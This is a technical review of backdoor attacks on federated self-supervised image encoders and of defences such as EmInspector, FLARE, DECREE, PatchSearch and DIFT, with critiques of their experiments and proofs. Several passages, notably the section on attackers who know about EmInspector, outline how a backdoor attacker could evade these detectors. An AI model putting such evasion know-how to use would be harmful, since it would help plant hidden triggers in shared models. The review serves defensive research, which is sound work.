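Qian and colleagues tested eight defences against their backdoor attack on FSSL: Krum, trimmed mean, FLTrust, FoolsGold, FLAME, RFLBAT, FLARE and their own, EmInspector (Embedding Inspector). When 20% of clients were malicious and shared one trigger, the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 was between 99.4% and 100% with the seven transferred defences and 17.7% with EmInspector. The result needs a close look because Qian and colleagues also chose the settings of the other seven defences and which attackers to test.

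### How EmInspector decides which clients to drop

EmInspector runs on the server after the clients have sent in their encoders and before the server averages them. The server needs a small set of inspection images, which can be unlabelled. By default, Qian and colleagues drew 100 at random from the training set. For each inspection image *x*, the server computes every client's embedding of *x* and adds up how similar it is to the embeddings from all other clients:

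$$d_i(x)=\sum_{j\neq i} s\big(f(x;\theta_i),\,f(x;\theta_j)\big)$$

As before, *s* is cosine similarity and *f(x; θ<sub>i</sub>)* is the embedding that client *i*'s encoder gives to *x*. The server uses the larger of the mean and the median of these sums as a threshold. Every client whose sum reaches the threshold gains a point, and every other client loses one. After the last inspection image, the server drops all clients with a positive score and averages the remaining encoders as usual. Scores reset to zero each round.

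If the server flags a client on *k* of 100 images, that client's score is 2*k* − 100, so the server drops any client it flagged on more than half of the images. With ten clients, a round takes 1,000 encoder passes and 4,500 similarity calculations, which is little computation compared with one client's training.

This example uses invented similarities between five clients for one inspection image. Clients A, B and C are honest, and M1 and M2 are malicious. The similarity is 0.6 between A and B and between B and C, and 0.5 between A and C. The table gives the sums for three kinds of malicious pair. The two clients in the central pair have a similarity of 0.7 to each honest client and 0.9 to each other. Those in the distant pair have 0.2 to each honest client and 0.9 to each other. Those in the scattered pair have 0.55 to every other client.

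| Client | Central pair | Distant pair | Scattered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| B | 2.6 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| C | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| M1 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| M2 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Threshold | 2.72 | 1.52 | 2.22 |
| Clients flagged | M1, M2 | B | B |

With the central pair, A's sum is 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 2.5 and M1's is 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.9 = 3.0. The mean of the five sums is 2.72 and the median is 2.6, so the threshold is 2.72 and the server flags both malicious clients. With the distant pair, the malicious embeddings are just as similar to each other, but the server flags an honest client instead.

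That may seem odd for a method that looks for embeddings that are unusually alike, but it follows from the formula. Scale every embedding to length one, call the results *u<sub>i</sub>*, and let *U* be the sum of all of them. Then

$$d_i = u_i\cdot U - 1$$

A client's sum therefore depends only on how closely its embedding points in the average direction of all clients' embeddings. EmInspector flags the embeddings closest to that direction, so it catches colluding clients if their embeddings cluster near it.

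Qian and colleagues used the larger of the mean and median as the threshold to protect honest clients. The server can still flag more than half of the clients on an image, although they state that it flags fewer than half. This can happen when one embedding lies far from the others, because the mean can then drop below the median. For example, sums of 1.2, 2.6, 2.7, 2.8 and 2.9 have a mean of 2.44 and a median of 2.7, so the server flags three of the five clients. The server also flags at least one client on every image, even when nobody is attacking, because the largest sum always reaches the threshold.

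### FLARE starts from the opposite premise

FLARE also compares the embeddings that clients' models give to a few images on the server, but it treats a close match as a sign of honesty. Its designers, Wang and colleagues, noticed that poisoned models could have almost the same parameters as honest ones and still produce different embeddings. In their FMNIST example, the malicious client's average distance to the other models was clearly different from the honest clients'. FLARE counts how often each client is among the others' nearest neighbours and gives more weight to clients with higher counts.

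If backdoored encoders produce central embeddings, FLARE will give those encoders the most weight and EmInspector will drop them. If the embeddings are outliers, FLARE will give the encoders less weight and EmInspector will tend to keep them. Qian and colleagues measured an ASR of 100% on CIFAR-10 with FLARE in place, which is consistent with the backdoored embeddings in their experiments being central.

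Both teams may be right about the attackers they studied. The backdoor attackers in Wang and colleagues' tests penalised the distance between their own parameters and honest ones, which places no direct limit on the embeddings. Qian and colleagues' attackers used *L*<sub>2</sub> to constrain the embeddings, which FLARE compares. An attacker in labelled training could add a similar term, so the reversal may be due more to the attacker's loss function than to the absence of labels.

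FoolsGold, from *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, had already treated similarity between clients as a sign of an attack. But it compares their updates and uses only each client's closest match, so it misses a lone attacker. EmInspector compares embeddings and adds up each client's similarities to all clients, so it can in principle catch a lone attacker if the attacker's embeddings are central among the clients' embeddings.

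### The geometric argument for the premise

Qian and colleagues support their premise with the plot of 50 encoders' embeddings and a short proof about *L*<sub>1</sub>, the part of the attacker's loss that moves triggered images towards the reference image. They argue that an encoder cannot attend to the trigger alone, so training on triggered images also moves clean images towards the target class.

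They measured this effect with 50 images per class. A backdoored encoder represented images of other classes as more similar to images of the target class than a clean encoder did. This extra similarity grew during the first epochs of backdoor training, then shrank to a stable value. They suppose that it peaks early because the encoder relies on the rest of the image until it has learned to recognise the trigger.

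The next step concerns two backdoored encoders. The second term of *L*<sub>1</sub> keeps the reference image's embedding close to what the clean encoder gave, so both encoders have nearly the same target embedding *b*. Let *a* and *c* be the embeddings that the two encoders give to a clean image. The angle between *a* and *c* cannot be larger than the angle from *a* to *b* plus the angle from *b* to *c*. In terms of cosines, this means

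$$s(a,c)\;\ge\; s(a,b)\,s(b,c)-\sqrt{\big(1-s(a,b)^2\big)\big(1-s(b,c)^2\big)}$$

If both embeddings have the same similarity *s* to the target, the right-hand side is 2*s*² − 1. The attack raises *s*, which raises this lower bound. Qian and colleagues conclude that backdoored encoders are more likely to give similar embeddings.

The inequality is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it. *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (Schubert, 2021) also derives an upper bound, which is 1 whenever the two similarities are equal. Some embeddings reach the lower bound, so for a given *s*, the similarity of *a* and *c* can be anything between 2*s*² − 1 and 1.

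To see what decides where it falls, split each embedding into a part that points towards the target and a remainder at right angles to it. If *r* is the cosine similarity of the two remainders, then

$$s(a,c)=s^2+(1-s^2)\,r$$

| Similarity to the target, *s* | Lowest possible similarity (*r* = −1) | Similarity with unrelated remainders (*r* = 0) | Highest possible similarity (*r* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
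| 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.6 | −0.28 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 0.7 | −0.02 | 0.49 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1 |

The lower bound is positive only when *s* is above 0.71. Below that value it may add no information, because a standard ResNet-18 produces its embeddings by averaging non-negative numbers, so the similarity between two embeddings is never negative. Schubert also notes that low bounds are trivial for non-negative data.

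Similarity can fall even when the bound rises. Suppose that two clean encoders have *s* = 0.5 and that their embeddings of an image have a similarity of 0.9, which corresponds to *r* = 0.87. The attack raises *s* to 0.6 but lowers *r* to 0.5. The bound then rises from −0.50 to −0.28, while the similarity falls from 0.9 to 0.68. If *r* stays the same, a higher *s* does make the embeddings more alike, so the intuition behind the proof is reasonable, but it leaves out *r*.

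The same inequality gives a better argument if the fixed point is the global encoder's embedding of the clean image, not the target embedding. *L*<sub>2</sub> rewards each malicious client for staying close to this point. If two backdoored encoders each reach a similarity of 0.95 to it, their similarity to each other is at least 0.8, and at 0.99 it is at least 0.96. Honest encoders drift away from the point in various directions, so it probably lies near the middle of their embeddings.

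One of Qian and colleagues' results favours this second explanation. EmInspector identified every malicious client even when only 10% of clients were malicious. At that rate, a round of ten clients contained one attacker on average, so many rounds must have had no second backdoored encoder for the attacker's to resemble. Similarity among attackers therefore cannot explain the result, but closeness to the global encoder can.

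### What the comparison found

All eight defences faced the same attack, again with ten of 25 clients per round and 30 rounds of attack on a nearly trained encoder. Each client trained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR on two classes of CIFAR-10, four classes of CIFAR-100 or a random sample of STL-10. Nominally, 20% of the clients were malicious. To make the malicious clients harder to detect, Qian and colleagues had them train honestly for the first of ten local epochs in each round and plant the backdoor in the other nine.

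In the single-pattern attack, all malicious clients used the same trigger, while in the coordinated attack each used a different piece of it. The table gives the ASR for both attacks, single-pattern first. The top two rows come from a separate test of the attack without any defence.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 13.03% | 8.76% | 0.75% |
| Attack, no defence | 96.89% / 95.59% | 99.53% / 95.69% | 75.25% / 67.92% |
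| Krum | 100% / 99.43% | 100% / 99.80% | 99.97% / 92.08% |
| Trimmed mean | 99.47% / 97.33% | 99.31% / 98.40% | 97.68% / 86.79% |
| FLTrust | 99.51% / 98.33% | 99.83% / 99.95% | 99.33% / 99.79% |
| FoolsGold | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 86.63% / 73.10% |
| FLAME | 99.40% / 98.67% | 92.94% / 96.30% | 94.30% / 87.57% |
| RFLBAT | 99.80% / 99.93% | 99.18% / 99.93% | 97.34% / 99.69% |
| FLARE | 100% / 100% | 99.81% / 99.27% | 100% / 99.83% |
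| EmInspector | 17.71% / 13.28% | 8.78% / 10.25% | 0.21% / 0.42% |

None of the seven transferred defences brought the ASR below 73% on any dataset. EmInspector kept the ASR close to its level before the attack. Clean accuracy hardly differed between defences. On CIFAR-10 it ranged from 68.9% to 70.9%, compared with 70.5% for the encoder before the attack.

The largest rise above the pre-attack level under EmInspector is 4.7 percentage points, for the single-pattern attack on CIFAR-10. The backdoor probably did not cause this rise, because EmInspector identified all malicious clients in that test and none of their encoders should have entered the average. When Qian and colleagues changed the relative weights of *L*<sub>1</sub> and *L*<sub>2</sub>, EmInspector again identified all malicious clients, and the ASR ended between 13.6% and 14.3%. Ordinary variation between training runs could explain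 the difference, but the size of that variation is unknown because each setting has only one reported figure.

EmInspector also kept the ASR between 13.6% and 16.0% with ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and VGG-19. When all clients had similar data, it lowered the ASR from 91.4% to 12.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.6% to 0.9% on CIFAR-100. The test with similar data is useful because honest clients might have produced embeddings as similar to one another as the attackers' were.

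The attack's two losses come from BadEncoder, an earlier attack on centrally trained encoders, so it was not made to suit EmInspector. However, Qian and colleagues designed EmInspector after studying how this attack changes embeddings, an advantage the other seven defences' designers did not have.

### Why the attack did better against defences than without them

On CIFAR-100, the single-pattern attack had an ASR of 75.25% without a defence and 99.97% with Krum. Of the table's 42 figures for transferred defences, 39 are higher than the corresponding figure without a defence. The other three are all for the single-pattern attack on STL-10.

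The defences may really have helped the attackers. A rule that discards outlying updates will discard honest ones if the malicious ones are in the middle, which gives each remaining attacker more influence on the average. If a round has two malicious clients out of ten and the server drops four honest ones, the attackers' share rises from 20% to 33%. An increase of that size could matter a good deal, since raising the malicious share from 20% to 30% added 21 percentage points to the undefended ASR on CIFAR-100. Krum keeps only one client's update, so a single attacker can supply the whole update.

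The attack settings may also have differed. The description of the defence tests includes an honest first epoch, but that of the undefended attack does not mention one. The net effect of an honest epoch is hard to predict. It leaves less time for planting the backdoor, which should weaken the attack, but it also changes the parameters of the batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. In the undefended tests, attackers froze these layers because doing so made the backdoor stronger and more persistent.

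Qian and colleagues report that the ASR on CIFAR-100 fluctuates considerably from round to round once it is high, which they attribute to a learning rate that is too large for the attack. If the undefended run happened to end on a low value, all seven defences would look worse than no defence.

Some of the other results make it harder to tell which settings applied. Qian and colleagues say they tested EmInspector on different networks using the same settings as for the undefended attack. But their row for ResNet-18 combines the undefended ASR of 96.89% from the attack test with EmInspector's 17.71% from the defence comparison. Either those two tests used the same settings after all, or the two numbers are not directly comparable.

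Running plain averaging several times with the defence-test settings would settle whether transferred defences make an attack worse. Without that control, the CIFAR-100 figures do not show that they do. Still, none of the seven defences stopped the attack. Even the lowest ASR, 73.10% with FoolsGold, is about a hundred times the level before the attack.

### How the other defences were set up

Qian and colleagues ran each transferred defence with one fixed configuration. They configured Krum for three malicious clients and set trimmed mean to drop the two highest and two lowest values of each parameter. FLTrust's server trained its own encoder on 100 images for ten epochs, with the same settings as an honest client. For FoolsGold, FLAME and RFLBAT, they copied the settings from 3DFed, a framework for attacking federated learning. They list no settings for FLARE, although it is the closest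 rival to their own method.

Some of these choices are fair. FLTrust and EmInspector each had 100 images on the server, and Krum's setting is reasonable for rounds that contain two malicious clients on average. Trimmed mean has a smaller margin. If the server draws ten of 25 clients at random and five of the 25 are malicious, about 30% of rounds contain three or more malicious clients, more than trimmed mean would drop at either end.

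Tuning would probably not have made Krum or trimmed mean effective. If malicious updates lie near the centre of all the updates, trimming more values only raises the attackers' share of what remains. It is less clear whether tuning would have helped the other defences. FLTrust might have had a more reliable trusted update with a thousand images, and FLAME's noise and FoolsGold's choice of layer could both be adjusted. The settings from 3DFed suited a different training objective and may not be the best for contrastive training.

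Qian and colleagues tested EmInspector's settings more thoroughly than those of the other seven defences. They varied the number of inspection images from 10 to 100 and found that ten were enough on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while STL-10 needed up to 50. The defence still worked when they replaced the CIFAR-10 inspection images with 100 images of traffic signs. With random numbers instead of images, it worked only when 40% or more of the clients were malicious. These tests show that EmInspector does not depend on a carefully chosen set of images. The comparison would have been more even if they had searched over settings for the other seven in a similar way.

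### Honest clients that EmInspector drops

EmInspector never missed a malicious client in the identification tests, but it dropped some honest ones. Qian and colleagues measured how often it did so on CIFAR-10, using 100 inspection images and equal weights for the two attack losses. The last column shows the number of images on which the server flagged an honest client, calculated from the average score for honest clients.

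| Malicious clients | Honest clients dropped | Malicious clients dropped | Images on which the server flagged an average honest client |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | – | 47 |
| 10% | 20% | 100% | 45 |
| 20% | 5% | 100% | 40 |
| 30% | 2.83% | 100% | 37 |
| 40% | 0% | 100% | 30 |

EmInspector makes the most mistakes when there is no attack, because its threshold can then only divide honest clients from one another. Some will exceed it on more than half of the images, by chance or because their embeddings are typical. When attackers are present, their large sums raise the mean and push honest clients below the threshold. Using the mean alone as the threshold was worse and dropped 60% of honest clients when nobody attacked.

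Qian and colleagues regard the harm as negligible, since clean accuracy without an attack fell only from 71.06% to 70.64%. That seems right for their datasets. But a server that drops the clients with the most central embeddings will tend to discard clients with typical data and keep those with unusual data. The effect on accuracy could be larger if the defence ran from the first round instead of on a nearly trained encoder. A server operator also cannot treat a dropped client as a proven attacker, because EmInspector would flag about a third of the clients even if none were attackers.

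A higher cut-off might help. According to Qian and colleagues, the honest clients that EmInspector dropped by mistake always scored below 10, and malicious clients always scored above 40. The second figure cannot hold for every setting, because the malicious clients' average in one was only 40.2. If the server had dropped only clients scoring above 20, it would have spared all of these honest clients and probably still caught the attackers. Qian and colleagues did not test this cut-off. It would also make evasion easier, because the server could flag an attacker on 60 of 100 images without dropping it.

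The designers also tested a case where the operator knows roughly how many clients are malicious, which real operators rarely do. With 10% malicious clients, the server flagged the 30% of clients with the highest sums on each image, to leave a margin for error. It caught all the malicious clients and dropped no honest ones.

### Attackers who know about EmInspector

The attackers in the main comparison did not know which defence the server used. Qian and colleagues also tested EmInspector against three adaptive attackers, who knew the server was running it and changed their attacks accordingly.

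In one test, each malicious client used a different reference image, so that their embeddings would have less in common. In another, each malicious client trained the global encoder on its own data and used the result, instead of the shared global encoder, as the clean encoder in its losses. Qian and colleagues ran both tests with 20% and 30% malicious clients and with single and coordinated triggers. The ASR stayed between 13.9% and 15.5% on CIFAR-10, between 7.9% and 9.0% on STL-10, and below 1% on CIFAR-100.

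These figures are about as low as without an attack, but Qian and colleagues report no undefended control for them. Malicious clients with different reference images move triggered images towards different points, which could weaken the backdoor once the server averages their encoders. A low ASR could therefore mean either that EmInspector caught the attackers or that the modified attack would have failed anyway. Detection rates would have shown which, but the researchers give none for these tests. They also report no test in which attackers made both changes at once, so the malicious clients in each test still shared either a clean encoder or a reference image.

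The third test did include an undefended run, but the attack failed in it. Qian and colleagues replaced cosine similarity in the attacker's losses with mean squared error or cross-entropy. Without any defence, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was 18.57% and 17.55%, and on the other two datasets it was also close to its pre-attack level. They take this as a sign that evading EmInspector would require a new kind of loss function. But because the attack failed even on an unprotected server, the test provides no information about EmInspector.

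Mean squared error was an unpromising choice in any case. As Schubert notes, the squared distance between two vectors of length one is 2 − 2*s*, where *s* is their cosine similarity. Averaged over 512 dimensions, this is (1 − *s*)/256. An attacker who scales the embeddings to length one and multiplies the loss by 256 is therefore running the original attack, which produces encoders that EmInspector already catches. Without the factor of 256, the loss changes so slowly that the attack may hardly train at a learning rate chosen for cosine similarity. Qian and colleagues also tried other optimisers, such as Adam, but still struggled to reach a high ASR.

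A more direct approach would be to make malicious embeddings as scattered as honest ones. In the five-client example, the scattered pair escapes because it is no more similar to the other clients than honest clients are to each other. A real attacker could train a few honest encoders on its own images to see how far they drift from the global encoder, then relax *L*<sub>2</sub> until the backdoored encoders drift about as far. The server in the main comparison flagged malicious clients on about 77 of 100 images, so those clients would need to avoid the flag on about 27 more.

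Qian and colleagues varied the weight of *L*<sub>2</sub>, and the results suggest that changing this parameter alone is not enough to evade detection. The malicious clients' average score rose from 54 to 94 when *L*<sub>1</sub> had five times the weight of *L*<sub>2</sub>, making them easier to detect. It fell to 40 when the ratio was reversed, which still means a flag on 70 images. The rise to 94 is evidence against the idea that *L*<sub>2</sub> alone explains the bunching. A strong pull towards the shared target seems to bunch the embeddings too, as the original argument predicts. An attacker would probably need a loss term that directly penalises similarity to the other malicious encoders and to the global one.

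Attackers could also train honestly for longer within each round. Qian and colleagues describe attackers who train honestly for any number of their ten epochs before planting the backdoor, but the default is one. Five or eight honest epochs would let each malicious encoder first drift like an honest one, but would weaken the backdoor. Wang and colleagues, who designed the HPE attack, later reported a high ASR against six defences, including EmInspector, though they used MoCo v2 and only five clients.

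## Defences that inspect the encoder or the training data

Most defences that inspect the finished encoder, the training images or a user's later inputs were developed for centralised self-supervised training, where one party holds all the data. A few were developed for labelled training. Researchers who design attacks on FSSL now use these defences as baselines. How informative such a test is depends on what the defence needs access to and whether anyone in a federation has that access.

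### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse was designed for classifiers trained on labelled data. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier assign any image to that class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the classifier probably has a backdoor. An anomaly index measures how far that class stands out, and a value above 2 counts as a detection.

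An encoder has no classes, so the defender must train a downstream classifier and scan that. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) showed in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* that the result depends on the classifier's task. They planted a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 encoder, with an image of the digit one from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, as the target. A classifier for SVHN had an anomaly index of 2.18, but classifiers for STL-10 and traffic signs, built on the same encoder, had 1.23 and 1.49 and passed as clean. Scanning one classifier therefore reveals little about others built on the same encoder.

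DECREE, the method that Feng and colleagues proposed instead, scans the encoder itself. It exploits how alike triggered images become. Under a clean encoder, the embeddings of 1,024 random CIFAR-10 images had an average cosine similarity of 0.22, or 0.29 with the trigger added. Under a backdoored encoder, the trigger raised the average from 0.24 to 0.99. DECREE searches for the smallest pattern that has this effect:

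$$\min_{m,\,t}\ \lVert m\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p,q} s\big(f(x'_p),\,f(x'_q)\big) > 0.99,\qquad x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,t$$

The mask *m* sets how much of each pixel the pattern *t* replaces, and the sum runs over all pairs in a batch of *N* images. DECREE flags the encoder if the smallest mask amounts to less than a tenth of the image.

With that one threshold, DECREE flagged 330 of 333 backdoored encoders and 2 of 111 clean ones. It used 1,000 unlabelled images, but it still found a small pattern with 50 and worked with images from a different dataset. A scan of a CIFAR-10 encoder took 15 to 20 seconds.

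The test's choice of attacks favoured DECREE. When the attack target was an image, Feng and colleagues kept only encoders whose ASR was at least 99%, and all the triggers were patches. DECREE missed two attacks outside these limits: Saha and colleagues' data poisoning, whose ASR was below 10% in this replication, and CTRL, which spreads its trigger over the whole image. In both cases the smallest mask covered about 23% of the image.

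Feng and colleagues also tried an adaptive attacker, who adds a loss term that makes triggered images less alike.

| Weight of the added term | Size of the smallest mask | ASR | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.056 | 99.7% | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.084 | 93.6% | Yes |
| 1 | 0.140 | 69.9% | No |
| 2 | 0.276 | 31.0% | No |

They take the falling ASR as a sign that evasion is hard, but a backdoor that works seven times in ten and passes the scan is still serious. A weight between 0.5 and 1 would probably give the attacker a somewhat higher ASR without detection.

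### Searching the training images

*Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2023) presents PatchSearch, which removes poisoned images and trains a new encoder on the rest. The defender first trains an encoder on the suspect data and sorts its embeddings into 1,000 clusters. For a given image, Grad-CAM finds the patch that contributes most to the image's cluster assignment. The defender pastes this patch onto 1,000 other images and counts how many switch to that image's cluster. A trigger makes far more images switch than an ordinary patch of fur or sky does.

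Scoring every image would be slow, so PatchSearch samples two images per cluster, discards the quarter of clusters with the lowest scores, and repeats. It therefore scores only about 8,000 of the 127,000 images in ImageNet-100. The defender then uses the 20 highest-scoring patches to train a small classifier that recognises the trigger, and deletes every image it flags.

Tejankar and colleagues tested PatchSearch on a vision transformer, a larger network than ResNet-18, trained with MoCo v3. The attacker had poisoned half of the target class, or 0.5% of all images. PatchSearch lowered the ASR from 34.5% to 0.8%, close to the 0.5% of a clean encoder. With ResNet-18 and MoCo v2, the backdoor was too weak for PatchSearch to find, so they reused the images they had filtered with the vision transformer. PatchSearch therefore needs an encoder that has learned the backdoor well. That could be a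 problem in FSSL, where experiments often use ResNet-18 and averaging may weaken a backdoor that comes from poisoned images alone.

They also tried i-CutMix, which pastes a random crop of one training image into another. It lowered the ASR to 4.9% without any search and raised clean accuracy from 70.6% to 75.6%. Honest clients in FSSL could each adopt it on their own, but a malicious client controls its own training and could leave it out.

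*Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (Qian, Xue and colleagues, 2023) replaces the Grad-CAM step in PatchSearch. Its method, PoisonCAM, covers parts of each image with 256 random square masks and records which ones change the image's cluster. If hiding a region changes the cluster, that region probably contains the trigger. The later steps follow PatchSearch.

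They report that PoisonCAM is far more precise than PatchSearch, but the comparison relies on their own re-run of PatchSearch. The table compares the results of that re-run with those Tejankar and colleagues published for the same network, training method and poisoning rate.

| | PatchSearch, original test | PatchSearch, re-run | PoisonCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images removed | 1,567 | 12,808 | 1,571 |
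| Share of poisoned images found | 98.8% | 84.4% | 98.7% |
| Share of removed images that were poisoned | 48.3% | 5.4% | 49.3% |
| ASR after retraining | 0.8% | 4.8% | 0.7% |

PoisonCAM performs almost identically to PatchSearch as originally reported. PatchSearch did much worse when Qian, Xue and colleagues re-ran it using the official code but their own backdoored encoders, and they do not explain why. PoisonCAM's advantage may therefore be an artefact of the re-run.

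*DIFT* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a newer method, works during training. It relies on the observation that the embeddings of poisoned images lie unusually close together. After each pass over the data, the defender measures the distance from every embedding to its *k*-th nearest neighbour and marks the images with the smallest distances as suspects. Some clean images are also densely packed, so the defender compares each suspect with ten known clean images per class and keeps as suspects only those that are far from every class. Once the set of suspects stops changing, the defender adds similar images to it, fine-tunes the encoder to push the suspects' embeddings apart, and finishes training on the remaining images.

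Zhu and colleagues' proof that poisoned embeddings cluster adds little evidence that they do. The share *γ* of poisoned images enters their bound only through the factor 1 − *γ*²(1 − 1/*C*), where *C* is the strength of the attack. When 1% of images are poisoned, this factor is at least 0.9999, so the bound is practically the same as without an attack. Another step assumes that the attack draws the embeddings of pairs of triggered images together, which is what the proof should establish. Their measurements are better evidence. For SimCLR on CIFAR-10, the distances to the known clean images clearly separated poisoned images from densely packed clean ones.

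### When triggered and clean embeddings overlap

DIFT would fail if triggered images were mixed in with clean images of the target class. Li, Pang and colleagues argue in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (2022) that contrastive training tends to produce this mixture. Their attack, CTRL, poisons 1% of the training images, all from the target class, by strengthening certain frequencies in the colour channels. The change is hard to see and survives cropping. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, its ASR was 85.3%.

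They explain the attack with a simple model, in which the embedding of a triggered image is a mixture of the embeddings of the image *x* and the trigger *e*:

$$f(x\oplus e) = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,f(e)$$

The contrastive objective raises the similarity between two views of this image. Writing the second view with a plus sign and multiplying out the two mixtures gives, among other terms,

$$\alpha(1-\alpha)\big(f(x)\cdot f(e^+) + f(e)\cdot f(x^+)\big)$$

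Training therefore moves the trigger's embedding towards the target class's embeddings. The factor *α*(1 − *α*) is 0.25 when image and trigger contribute equally and 0.09 when either contributes nine tenths, so a very faint or very dominant trigger creates a weaker link.

Li and colleagues took 1,000 triggered images, found the 100 clean embeddings nearest to each, and counted how many belonged to the target class. As they strengthened the trigger, the share rose from 0 to 100% and then fell back to 0. The attack success rate also rose and fell, with a lag, whereas in labelled training it rose to about 100% and stayed there. A labelled classifier can learn to give triggered and target-class images the same label even if their embeddings are far apart, but an attack on self-supervised training depends on the embeddings being close.

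This closeness is a problem for defences that rely on triggered images forming a separate group. SCAn, a detector developed for labelled training, looks for classes whose embeddings seem to be a mixture of two groups. Li and colleagues tested it at a threshold that falsely flagged 0.5% of clean images.

| Training | Trigger | Triggered images that SCAn detected |
|---|---|---|
| With labels | Small patch | 97% |
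| With labels | Frequency change | 63% |
| Without labels (CTRL) | Frequency change | 28% |

SCAn's performance fell by 34 percentage points when the trigger changed, and by another 35 when the labels were removed. This comes close to the experiment missing for defences based on client updates, in which only the labels change. It covers only one defence and one dataset, but it suggests that part of the difficulty comes from self-supervised training itself.

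Activation clustering, which looks for a separate cluster of poisoned images within a class, needs labels. Even when Li and colleagues supplied them, it rated some clean classes as more suspicious than the target class. Neural Cleanse had an average anomaly index of 0.72 and missed the backdoor in every trial. But it looks for small patterns and CTRL changes the whole image, so the trigger alone may explain that failure. Adding strong random noise to the training images lowered the ASR to 16% and reduced accuracy by 2.1 points, though a defender would not know in advance how much noise to add.

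*On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) also concludes that contrastive backdoors need their own defences. But the triggered images may overlap less with the target class than they appear to. Li and colleagues checked which class the nearest clean images belonged to, but not how near they were. A tight clump of triggered images just outside the target class would also score 100%, and DIFT could still detect it.

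An attacker who controls training in FSSL can influence how tightly triggered images cluster. Steering them all towards one reference image should produce the dense clump that DECREE and DIFT look for. If the attacker instead steers them towards many images of the target class, they would spread out among clean images, but this might lower ASR.

*SABRE-FL* (2025) studies a federated setting where it is more reasonable to assume that poisoned embeddings can be separated from clean ones. Clients jointly learn a prompt, a short sequence of numbers that adapts a vision-language model to a task. The attacker adds a learned, nearly invisible noise pattern to images, which moves their embeddings towards a target class. The server detects poisoned updates with a classifier trained on embeddings of other data to recognise poisoning. In tests on five datasets, backdoors succeeded less often with this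 defence than with trimmed mean, median, norm bounding or FLAME.

SABRE-FL's success in prompt learning is weak evidence that a similar detector would work in FSSL. Prompt learning normally leaves the image encoder frozen, so an attacker can choose the noise but cannot change how the encoder represents it. In FSSL, the attacker trains the encoder and can reshape the embeddings that the detector would examine.

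### Removing the backdoor from a finished encoder

Saha and colleagues' distillation defence trains a new encoder to imitate the suspect one on clean images, and makes no assumption about what triggered embeddings look like. Tejankar and colleagues compared it with PatchSearch using ResNet-18, MoCo v2 and a fully poisoned target class. The last column gives the number of triggered test images, out of 4,950 from other classes, that the classifier wrongly put in the target class.

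| Encoder | Clean images used, as a share of the training set | Clean accuracy | Triggered images in target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | – | 50.1% | 1,683 |
| Distilled | 25% | 44.6% | 38 |
| Distilled | 10% | 38.3% | 45 |
| Distilled | 5% | 32.1% | 54 |
| PatchSearch | None | 49.4% | 50 |
| Never poisoned | – | 49.9% | 23 |

Distillation nearly eliminated the backdoor in every case, but accuracy fell sharply as the number of clean images shrank. Even 5% of this training set is more than 6,000 images, while the server in the EmInspector experiments held 100.

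*SSLDefender* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines distillation with unlearning, which means training a network further so that it forgets something specific. Distillation requires images on which one encoder can imitate another, and unlearning generally requires real or reconstructed examples of what the network should forget. Researchers who test SSLDefender in a federated setting should therefore report where both sets of images came from.

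### Checking each image at the time of use

Beatrix, another detector designed for supervised learning, examines correlations between a network's internal features. It learns the usual correlations for clean images of each class and flags incoming images that deviate from them. It therefore needs clean images sorted by class and access to those internal features.

*DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2025) and *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) try to reconstruct a picture from its embedding. *DeDe* trains a decoder to do this, while *DEFUSE* uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator. If the embedding of a triggered cat picture produces an aeroplane or a meaningless image, the mismatch exposes the backdoor.

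Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Defense*, look for the same kind of mismatch without generating pictures. They build on the finding that large encoders, trained independently, come to agree on which images are similar. Each incoming image passes through the suspect encoder and through *K* trusted reference encoders. A further network converts these embeddings into comparable vectors, *h<sub>s</sub>* for the suspect encoder and *h<sub>k</sub>* for reference *k*, and computes an energy:

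$$E = -\Big(a\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos(h_s,h_k) + b\Big)$$

Training on clean images sets the constants *a* and *b*. The network learns to give a low energy when all the embeddings come from the same image and a high energy when the suspect encoder's embedding comes from a different one. In use, a high energy signals a possible trigger. A second version of the network replaces the suspect embedding with one that fits the references. Neither version needs labels, triggered examples or the suspect encoder's parameters.

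The test used two public encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, as references. The average ASR over seven attacks on a self-supervised vision transformer fell from 99.18% to 3.43%. Accuracy on triggered images rose from 0.60% to 66.49%, and clean accuracy rose slightly. The rival method DeDe also lowered the ASR but lost most of its clean accuracy.

Chen, Dong and colleagues also prove that an ideal energy function separates matched embeddings from randomly mismatched ones, by a margin that grows with how much the encoders agree. But an attack does not produce random mismatches. If the trigger makes the encoder embed a lorry like a van, the false embedding may fit the references fairly well.

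The defence also depends on which references stay clean. With four references, compromising SigLIP2 alone raised the ASR to 25.7% and cut clean accuracy from 62.5% to 32.7%, while compromising any one of the others left the ASR at zero. Compromising both SigLIP2 and DINOv2, the pair in the main test, raised the ASR to 70.3%.

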